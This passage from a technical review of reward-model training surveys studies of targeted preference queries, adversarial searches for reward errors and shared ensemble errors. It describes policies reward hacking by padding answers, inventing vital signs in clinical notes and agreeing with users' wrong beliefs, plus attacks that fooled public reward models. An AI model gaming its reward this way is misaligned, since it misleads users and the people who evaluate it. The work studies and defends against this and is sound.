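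The pool cannot be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also drew their candidates from the current policy. They used a different estimator, an ensemble trained on the labels, which can indicate where the reward model lacks data. A policy's entropy only shows that it could write many different responses. It may be high on a request for a poem even if the reward model accurately predicts which poems people like. The negative result therefore counts against this entropy-based rule more than against ensembles. Gleave and Irving provide more direct evidence against ensembles, because theirs did not beat random selection on summaries, although they used fully fine-tuned copies of one model.

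The judge defines what counts as an improvement. AI systems supplied the labels in all four main language-model studies above. A simulated rater with consistent preferences is easier to learn from than a group of people who disagree, and when Zhou and Biyik switched from a formula to crowdworkers, targeting stopped helping. If the judge is weak, a policy can also raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

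A factorial experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would keep the policy, the number of candidates and the label budget fixed, and test each selection rule on both a varied pool and a pool from the current policy. Repeating the experiment with human labels and a second, independent judge would show whether targeting still saves labels outside the simulation.

### The computing cost of selection

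Targeting queries is worthwhile only if it costs less than the labels it saves. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they concluded that saving more labels was already bringing diminishing returns.

Oh and colleagues found that targeting gave no reliable improvement over random selection and made each cycle take 20.2 times as long. A full cycle of generating candidates, selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with targeting and 8.95 seconds with random selection.

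Targeting can also require little extra compute. The ensemble that Asghari and colleagues used is small compared with the reward model, and their online method generates 16 responses per prompt even when it selects pairs at random, so choosing the most uncertain pair doesn't require generating more.

Melikidze and colleagues used about 32 GPU-hours to select pairs and about 600 to generate the responses. They used another 600 to judge every response, but this was for research convenience, and a real project would judge only the selected pairs. By a rough calculation from these figures, generating 30 responses for each of 10,000 prompts and selecting from them would take about 105 GPU-hours, while generating two responses for each of 60,000 prompts would take about 40. Targeting would therefore need about 65 extra GPU-hours to save 50,000 labels. If a GPU-hour costs $3, the extra computation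 would cost about $200.

Hakimi and colleagues paid about eight cents for each human label in their study of TikTok comments, and about a tenth of a cent for each AI label. At those prices, 50,000 human labels would cost about $4,200, so targeting would easily save more than it costs. The same number of AI labels would cost $56, so labeling everything would be cheaper than targeting.

The case for targeting is much weaker when training a reward model, which needed 40,000 targeted comparisons. Targeting would take about 380 extra GPU-hours, or $1,100, to save 20,000 human labels worth about $1,700. The saving could be larger, since comparing two long responses usually takes more work than labeling a short comment. Expert labels would increase it further, because a medical or legal comparison can cost many times as much while the computing cost stays the same.

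## Designing a test of whether misgeneralization fell

Targeting may only reduce the number of labels needed, in which case enough extra random labels would produce the same reward model. Or it may change what the reward model ends up rewarding in a way that no number of random labels could. A comparison at one label budget can't distinguish these outcomes, so a test needs several budgets and a set of shifted cases, meaning situations unlike those in the training comparisons.

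### Two learning curves

The error rates below are invented. Each is the share of shifted cases where a reward model picks the wrong response. One such case is a choice between a short accurate summary and a long inaccurate one.

| Labels | Targeted queries | Random queries, if targeting only saves labels | Random queries, if targeting changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 40% | 40% |
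| 4,000 | 18% | 28% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| 64,000 | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If targeting only saves labels, random selection needs four times as many labels at each step but still gets down to 10%. If targeting changes the result, random selection levels off at 30%. With 1,000 labels, targeting leads by 12 points in both cases.

Real curves may never flatten so clearly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The highest gold reward reached by optimizing against each trained model grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If each targeted label were worth ten random ones on such a curve, the gap in gold reward between targeted and random labeling would shrink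 by only about a fifth between 1,000 and 100,000 labels, and it would be easy to mistake for a permanent difference.

It is therefore safer to count how many random labels are needed to match each targeted result. A steady ratio of random to targeted labels suggests that targeting saves labels. A growing ratio suggests that random selection is leveling off, although it could still be improving, only more slowly. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive query selection to future work, so targeted labels may not follow the same curve.

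### When the choice of data changes the limit

Both methods should approach the same reward if the pool covers the relevant cases and the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its weights matches people's true preferences. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* by simulating people who accept or decline gambles. Their model assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people did choose that way, questions picked for information gain ended with nearly the same error as random questions but reached it sooner.

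In the next simulation, people followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of risky choices, with settings that no version of the assumed model could match. This time, the error leveled off at a higher value with informative questions than with random ones. Assuming that people's choices were noisier reduced this problem, but it also means a learner can infer less from each answer.

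A small example shows why more labels don't help. Suppose people prefer the longer of two short summaries but the shorter of two long ones, and the reward model can only learn a single preference about length that applies to every pair. In the pool, 80% of pairs contain two short summaries and the rest contain two long ones. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs learns to reward length, which is right on 80% of the pool. If a selection rule instead draws 70% of its queries from the long pairs, the model learns to penalize length and is right on only 20% of the pool. But if 80% of the pairs in later use are long, the model trained on the rule's selections is right on 80% of them, and the model trained on random pairs is right on 20%.

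Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a misspecified model into three parts:

error = average of (b − t)² + average of (m − b)² + 2 × average of (b − t)(m − b)

Here t is the true value, b is the prediction of the best model in the assumed class, and m is the prediction of the learned model. All averages are over the test cases. The choice of training data does not affect the first part. The last part is positive when m differs from b in the same direction as the built-in error, and negative when it differs in the opposite direction.

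Since b is the best available model on the test cases, the sum of the last two parts can't be negative. So under this measure, no selection rule can do better in the long run than random queries drawn from the situations where the model will be used. Targeting can improve the long-run result only when random queries come from somewhere else, as they usually do for a developer who has training prompts but not future ones.

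This may affect large neural networks less. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found that correcting for the uneven selection of training data helped in linear regression, where each example shifts the whole function. For neural networks, where an example mostly affects predictions for nearby inputs, the correction did little or made results worse. But a flexible network is still misspecified if its input lacks something people care about.

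### Controls

A targeted search through synthesized comparisons changes both the pool and the way of choosing from it. To separate these, researchers need random selection from the same synthesized pool, and ideally all four combinations. These final error rates are again invented:

| Pool | Random queries | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy's responses | 30% | 27% |
| Current policy's responses plus synthesized ones | 13% | 10% |

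Someone who ran only the first and last of these four would credit targeting with a 20-point improvement, though 17 of those points come from the wider pool. Reddy and colleagues made the kind of comparison that separates the two effects when they drew queries at random from ReQueST's generator.

The random arm also needs fresh responses from the current policy throughout training, as in Oh and colleagues' random baseline. Both arms should get the same number of labels, counting any used to start the ensemble or tune the selection rule.

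Policy training also has to be the same across the comparison. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models trained with human critiques, used the same prompts, starting policy, settings and number of training steps, so that only the frozen reward model differed. Its evaluators were independent of those reward models. A targeting experiment needs to freeze its reward models after the last label and train new policies from one starting point, because the policies that helped collect the labels have already diverged.

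In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open a particular drawer, using either a learned visual reward or the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. Training on the second, true reward is a useful control, because any failure that grows only under the learned reward is probably due to that reward and not to the training algorithm.

Each repeat with a new seed should rerun query selection, since a different early label can change all the later queries. Luo, Xu and colleagues ran five training runs per reward for their main comparison and used a permutation test, which measures how often shuffling the runs between the two groups would give a difference at least as large. With five runs in each group, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008, which is what they obtained. With three runs in each group it is 0.10, so this test cannot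 reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Why accuracy and win rate are not enough

Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source doesn't measure performance on cases that source lacks. Even when a test set includes those cases, the average can hide errors on them. In the drawer task, Luo, Xu and colleagues found that a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Only about one in six failures were of this kind, so they barely affected the overall figure.

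Accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on the reward model will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four language models against 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in gold reward was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

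They explain this partly by showing that many errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never produces. Scoring a common but mediocre response too low can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on it. Fewer errors therefore don't guarantee a better policy, so a test of misgeneralization should measure both the number of errors and the quality of the policy.

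Win rate measures the policy, but usually on ordinary prompts and by one judge's preferences. It can also rise while the policy gets worse, as in the run by Oh and colleagues that ended in empty responses.

### What to measure

The most informative measure of the policy is its gold reward at many points during optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted this formula to best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n responses:

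gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Suppose α is 1 for both reward models, while β is 0.35 after training with labels on randomly chosen queries and 0.20 after training with labels on targeted ones. The gold rewards are then 0.58 and 0.67 at n = 4, but 0.36 and 1.25 at n = 1,000, so a test with light optimization would miss most of the difference.

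*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced βd with β log d for reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement. Matching the two methods on KL divergence therefore doesn't match how much they have optimized, so both arms of the test should use the same algorithm.

Accuracy can start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model against a proxy reward and checked its answers on 84 held-out questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.333.

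A single gold score can miss a growing failure, however, so researchers should count the failures they are worried about separately. Training the drawer-opening robot on the learned reward raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training on the learned reward raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

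Some misgeneralization can be predicted before training. Luo, Xu and colleagues argue that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. On a block-stacking task, they used this rule to predict which of three arrangements the policy would exploit. Training raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two. Applying the same calculation to the starting policy's behavior would show whether targeted labels had removed the incentive for the wrong outcome.

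For the reward model itself, the main measure is the rate of confident errors on shifted cases. The two arms' uncertainty estimates may be on different scales, so a fairer comparison calibrates both models on the same data, then counts the errors each makes with a predicted probability above a fixed threshold, such as 90%. Researchers should also report the total error rate, since a model can avoid confident errors by never predicting a probability above the threshold.

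Where the true reward is known, researchers can also measure regret in new environments, as Mindermann and colleagues did, to see how much true reward the agent loses because of the reward model's errors. These environments should differ from the training environments in a planned way, such as having a new starting point. The agent should plan or train afresh in each one, because a policy carried over from training can fail even when the learned reward is correct.

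### Test sets built from disagreement

Shifted cases are hard to collect by hand. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for them automatically. Their method, PMDC, uses the idea behind targeted queries to build a test set instead of a training set:

1. Collect several responses to each prompt from a varied group of language models.
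2. Score every response with all the reward models, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each two reward models, pick the response pairs on which their reward gaps differ most.
4. Ask a judge which response is better, and give a win to a reward model that is right when its rival is wrong.
5. Turn the wins into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model.

If one reward model scores two responses 0.8 and 0.3 and another scores them 0.2 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.5 and −0.4, and the discrepancy is 0.9.

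Luo, Cao and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five responses each. They selected ten response pairs for each of the 45 possible matchups between models, 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the pairs, and on a sample of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The resulting ranking of the reward models was stable across five repeats, while choosing the same number of pairs at random gave much noisier rankings. It also differed considerably from the RewardBench 2 ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent model, came last, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs.

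A test of targeting would compare the reward model trained on targeted labels with the one trained on random labels. People would then provide a few hundred judgments on the pairs where the two models' preferences differ most.

But the result only shows how the models compare with one another. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, close to the 50% that results when two models always choose opposite responses and one must be right. If every model improved equally, the average would still be about 50%. The method also selects extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in use. Rescaling can distort the selection too, because one extreme score squeezes all of a model's other scores together.

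The most serious gap is that PMDC is unlikely to select a pair on which the targeted and random reward models make the same mistake, and if it did, neither model would get a win. Researchers therefore also need people to write shifted cases before the experiment, without seeing either model's scores.

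## What experiments show about reward errors outside the training data

Few experiments have tested whether targeted training data works better than ordinary data on cases unlike the original comparisons. Researchers found large improvements only when they generated new cases that exposed errors in the reward. Nobody has yet shown a reliable improvement of this kind from selecting existing cases on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

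### Training a policy to find errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second policy to search for errors. Their method, Adv-RM, came from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. It trains the adversarial policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores high and another scores low. Searching for disagreement alone would not be enough, because both models may rate a response as good and differ only on how good it is. The adversarial policy therefore earns:

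R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above a threshold

R₁ is the target model's score and R₂ is the other model's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and any response below it gets a lower reward than every response above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ, the weight on R₂, from 8 to 12. Suppose λ is 10, and R₁ and R₂ are 3 and 0.5 for one response and 1 and −1.5 for another. The scores differ by 2.5 in both cases, but the first response gets a reward of 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, and the second gets 1 − 10 × (−1.5) = 16.

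Each round of Adv-RM has four steps:

1. Train the adversarial policy against the current target.
2. Keep the responses that score above the threshold and have a far larger weighted gap than ordinary responses do.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and record the ordinary response as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and retrain the reward model from scratch.

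After two rounds the attack stopped working, so they stopped there.

The first test of the Adv-RM attack was a simulation in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The two smaller reward models differed only in the order of their training data. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target model scored a response above average but the response's gold reward was far below that of ordinary responses. Adv-RM succeeded on all the test prompts, with the best of four attempts counted for each. Training an ordinary policy for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1% of prompts, and replacing words with synonyms succeeded on none.

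The attack also worked on large public reward models. Human judges agreed that the reward model had ranked a pair wrongly in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to responses without punctuation.

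### When disagreement predicts quality

In the same simulation, Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between the two reward models predicted gold reward. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement accounted for less than 1% of the variation in gold reward. On the adversarial policy's responses the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation.

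This could help explain why Gleave and Irving gained nothing by selecting summaries on which their ensemble disagreed. In a pool of ordinary responses, most differences in disagreement may be noise. A search can push disagreement far beyond its usual range, where it more often indicates a real error.

The −0.70 correlation needs some caution because the paper uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and the weighted gap R₁ − λR₂, and does not specify which it plotted. If it plotted the weighted gap, the correlation may mostly reflect that the second reward model correctly scored these responses low.

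### More stable training, almost the same benchmark score

Bukharin and colleagues mainly tested whether policies could train longer against the new reward model before getting worse. Using real preference data, they trained eight-billion-parameter policies and had other AI models judge the policies' responses to 128 held-out prompts. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the simulation, Adv-RM raised the peak gold reward only slightly, and its main benefit was that the gold reward fell less afterward.

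Adv-RM raised the overall score on RewardBench, the public benchmark, only from 83.29 to 83.99, with a gain of about three points on difficult chat and a loss of about one on ordinary chat. A developer who relied on this benchmark alone would have seen little reason to use Adv-RM.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. They also compared Adv-RM with three other methods: averaging an ensemble's rewards, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and RRM, which adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts. RRM was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. This is evidence that searching for errors has a benefit beyond that of mixing in unrelated text. However, the experiment did not test adding 1,000 comparisons of ordinary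 responses, or 1,000 adversarial responses chosen at random.

### Labels assigned by assumption

Humans did not label the pairs that Adv-RM added to the training data. The method assumes that the ordinary response in each pair is better. This is usually true, but in the attacks on the two Nemotron models, human judges did not confirm it for about one pair in five. If the training pairs had a similar error rate, some would have taught the reward model to penalize good responses.

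Human labels would be a small part of the cost. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, including policy training, compared with 224 for conventional training. At $3 per GPU-hour, the extra computing costs about $1,300. Labeling 2,000 pairs would cost $160 at the eight cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, though comparing long responses would cost more.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also assumes its labels, but it searches for errors in both directions. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, its method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise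 the reward.

REFORM does this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that these influence the reward model most. The model is also most confidently right on these pairs, so a rule that selects uncertain pairs would skip them. If the reward model misranks an altered response against the other response in its original pair, REFORM adds the corrected comparison to the training data.

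The test used changes that the search had not produced. Another language model padded the responses, put harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. On average, reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy under these changes than those trained conventionally or with RRM, and they were about as accurate on unaltered responses. Doing well on independently chosen changes is better evidence of generalization than resisting the same attack again. However, the conventional models received no extra pairs, so the additional data could explain part of the improvement. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the altered responses in practice.

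### Equal label budgets, different sources

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of label sources. The researchers start with an AI judge that scores responses, use a few reference labels to correct it, and then train a policy against the corrected judge. They compare two groups that differ only in which responses are labeled, with the same number of labels and the same correction and training methods. One group labels ordinary responses from the starting policy, while the other uses envelope sampling to draw the kinds of responses the optimized policy is likely to produce.

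Their reasoning rests on a bound:

shortfall ≤ (β/2) × C × V

The shortfall is how much worse the final policy does than one trained on the true reward, after accounting for the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. β sets how hard training pushes for reward. V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on responses like those labeled. C is the largest possible ratio of a response's probability under a plausible final policy to its probability in the labeling sample. For a response that could become 50% of the final policy's output, the ratio is 50 if the response makes up 1% of the labeling sample and 2 if it makes up 25%.

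The envelope is the labeling distribution that minimizes C, assuming the true reward and the corrected judge are both fairly close to the original judge. In practice, the researchers train a policy against the original judge and sample from it, giving extra weight to its less likely responses.

In the first experiment, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another AI model supplied eight reference labels per group, and a third rewrote the judge's instructions in light of them. The results after 128 training updates are averages over three seeds:

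| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

At a rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight ordinary notes has only a 12% chance of including at least one such fabrication. The judge's completeness score rose in both groups, so someone checking only that score would have missed the problem. Physicians did not review the notes, and the reference model may itself make errors.

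The second experiment used trivia questions with known answers. A user stated a wrong belief, and the policy could give either the correct answer or the user's. The policy was wrong 3.1% of the time at first. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing the policy against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but it was 2.1% after 256 envelope labels.

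In this experiment, targeting reduced the number of labels needed but did not change the final error rate. Both methods reached the same rate once they had labeled all 116 possible answers. This took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 ordinary draws, a ratio close to 1 divided by the 3.1% error rate. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model, so the rarer the overrated responses are, the more labels random sampling needs.

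Many of the 14,000 ordinary draws were repeats, which a developer would not pay to label again. When only distinct answers are counted, the error rate after 58 labels was 36.9% with ordinary sampling and 19.4% with envelope sampling, and both methods needed 116 labels to finish. Repeats are rare in free text, so skipping them there would save far fewer labels.

Envelope sampling's improvement comes from labeling the kinds of responses that training will make common. It doesn't use an ensemble or choose the most uncertain cases. Labeling fresh samples from successive policies, as Bai and colleagues did weekly, might achieve much of the same improvement. The envelope sampling experiments also tested labeling samples from the judge-optimized policy without the extra weighting. The weighting was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad response by different amounts.

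### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction and adds it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that scores each transition (an action and the states before and after it). To find transitions where the written reward fails, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preference comparisons between its behavior and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the trained policy exploits an error in the reward, its behavior often looks worse than the reference policy's.

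A comparison of two long episodes doesn't show which transitions to correct, or whether to lower the reward of one episode or raise that of the other. PBRR therefore trains g on a loss with three parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × A + λ₂ × B

The preference loss is the standard Bradley–Terry loss. A is the average squared correction to both episodes in pairs that the written reward ranked correctly, so minimizing it keeps the rewards of those episodes mostly unchanged. B is the average squared correction to the preferred episode in pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly, so minimizing it pushes the method to lower the reward of the worse episode instead. The weights on A and B shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the method can still raise rewards that were too low.

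For example, suppose the written reward gives 10 to driving in circles, 6 to the reference behavior and 8 to an untried behavior that is actually best. A person prefers the reference behavior to driving in circles, so the reward needs correcting. If the correction raises the reference behavior to 11, the next policy will copy it. If the correction instead lowers driving in circles to 5, the next policy will choose the untried behavior.

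The experiments used four simulated tasks on which the written reward was known to fail:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behavior | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts treatment cost ahead of health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
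| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

A formula generated somewhat noisy preferences from the true reward. Two baselines selected queries by ensemble disagreement. One learned a reward from scratch, and the other, residual reward modeling, learned a correction to the written reward. Other baselines kept the policy close to the reference policy.

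After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR's policies earned more true reward than every baseline on three tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the fourth, highway traffic. In a repeat with nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round on those three tasks. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR on any task after the first round.

The tomato task shows how selecting by disagreement can fail. Residual reward modeling compared only episodes from its current policy, which all headed for the sprinkler. It learned to reward the three tomatoes along the way, and the policy never explored the upper half of the map. After 1,800 comparisons, the ensemble that learned from scratch instead rewarded entering any square with a tomato, so its policy kept returning to the same one.

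PBRR's improvement came from comparing episodes from the trained policy with episodes from a reference policy. The method labels every such pair of sampled episodes rather than selecting pairs by uncertainty. A reference policy with random weights worked about as well. When half the comparisons were between two episodes from the trained policy, early results got worse on two tasks, though final results on the pandemic task improved. The form of the correction also mattered, because PBRR was less stable and earned less reward with the ordinary preference loss alone. When the written reward was a random network, PBRR did not recover good performance on the tomato task.

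Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the finished rewards. The policies did almost as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. With much longer training, performance stayed steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell on the insulin task, so the insulin reward still had some exploitable errors. All these tests used the original environments, whereas Mindermann and colleagues measured regret in new ones.

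A theorem supports the method under strong assumptions. If people's preferences contain no errors and the comparisons cover everything both policies can do, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once training stops changing it. This guarantees very little if the reference policy is poor.

### Selecting prompts by disagreement

The experiments above don't isolate the effect of choosing cases by disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tried to do this in a small pilot in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with DPO for three rounds, either on prompts on which several judges disagreed strongly or on the same number of random prompts. A separate judge scored the results on 120 held-out prompts.

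The policy trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023. The 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not establish whether training on these prompts helps. The randomization test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.25, the smallest possible with three pairs. At least six pairs would be needed to get below 0.05.

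They ran a random control group but not the planned groups matched on response length, initial reward and size of the training updates. If high-disagreement prompts produced longer answers, for example, the pilot could not separate the effect of length from that of disagreement. The judges' average score also supplied the training labels, so targeting added no outside information about what people want. The held-out prompts were not chosen to test new situations.

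The paper's guarantees concern a different question: how much quality is lost by choosing the response with the highest average score from K candidates. If the judges' errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve, then:

expected loss in quality ≤ 2√(2v ln K)

Here v is the variance of the error that remains after averaging the judges. Suppose each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation 0.5. With 32 candidates, the limit is 5.3 for one judge and 4.2 for four, and it never falls below 3.7 however many judges there are. The guarantee does not cover a policy that keeps training against the judges unless their errors stay equally well behaved as the policy changes.

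Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate such a limit from real data, using grade-school math problems with known answers. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, compared with a typical variance estimate of 0.017. Every limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

Larger trials of query selection have not tested cases outside the training data either. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection rule, and saw fewer collapses for Gemma-2B in some settings but no consistent improvement. Results were also uneven in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks. In one comparison, their filter looked worse overall with queries chosen by disagreement than with random ones, because it did much worse on two of the 12 tasks.

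### Separating generation from selection

The table compares the design of the five studies of generated or selected cases.

| Study | Source of the added cases | Source of the labels | Equal amounts of added data | Random choice from the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Adversarial policy, then a filter | Assumption | No | No |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Reward-guided text generation | Assumption | No, against conventional training | No |
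| Dandapanthula and colleagues | Reweighted samples from a judge-optimized policy | AI model or answer key | Yes | No, random samples came from the starting policy |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Trained policy against reference policy | Formula | Yes | No |
| Afrin and Shihab | Existing prompts with high disagreement | Average of the judges | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the ReQueST experiments, none of the four studies with clear improvements compared its chosen cases with random ones from the same generator.

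Adv-RM's attack results roughly suggest how the benefit might divide between search and filtering. On the training prompts in the simulation, the full method met the strict criterion for a successful attack 93% of the time, compared with 73% without the filter and 3% for the overtrained ordinary policy. The search therefore found most of the errors, and the filter added about 20 percentage points to the success rate. These figures measure errors found, not how much the reward model improves after retraining. To measure that improvement, researchers could have people label 1,000 filtered and 1,000 unfiltered adversarial responses, train a reward model on each set, and test both on shifted cases that neither search produced.

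## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement misses any reward error that every member shares, and averaging the members' rewards doesn't correct it either.

### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab make this precise by splitting each member's error into two parts:

score from member k = true quality + c + u_k

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u_k is the individual error of member k. If the parts vary independently across responses and there are J members, then:

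variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores for one response, which does not depend on the shared error c. Adding members shrinks the individual part of the average score's error but leaves the shared part unchanged.

Suppose four members score two equally good summaries, one of them padded:

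| Summary | Members' errors | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary | 1, −1, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

Targeting by disagreement picks the ordinary summary, where disagreement is 125 times as high as for the padded one. The ensemble's average score for the ordinary summary is correct, so a policy trained on the average has no error to exploit there. The average overrates the padded summary by 2, so the policy will learn to pad. Measuring disagreement in predicted choices instead of rewards selects the same summary. If people compare each summary with a third one that is equally good and that every member scores correctly, the variance of the predicted probability is 0.034 for the ordinary summary and below 0.0001 for the padded one.

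More careful analysis of the scores would not reveal the shared error. The padded summary would get the same four scores if it really were better by 2 and the members had made almost no errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding a shared error therefore requires either an extra assumption or outside information, such as a human label.

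*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy trained on the average of n reward models approaches the policy that would result from the reward-model training procedure's expected reward, and that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A larger ensemble therefore brings the policy closer to the best one available if the procedure is right on average, but closer to one that pads its answers if the procedure tends to produce reward models that favor length. Some guarantees for uncertainty-aware training assume that there is no shared error. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) treats each estimated reward as the true reward plus noise that averages zero.

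Averaging is still worthwhile. Afrin and Shihab used judges to pick the best of several answers to math problems. Compared with using a single judge, averaging five reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107, but it raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by only 2.8 percentage points.

### Different pretraining, same bad habits

Gleave and Irving had suggested giving each member its own pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried this with T5, a language model small enough to pretrain repeatedly. At each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, they pretrained five copies with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task. They then compared five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles of the same size whose members shared a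 pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. This extra variety helped ensembles choose better summaries. At the largest size, summaries chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

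Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that the more varied ensembles had kept:

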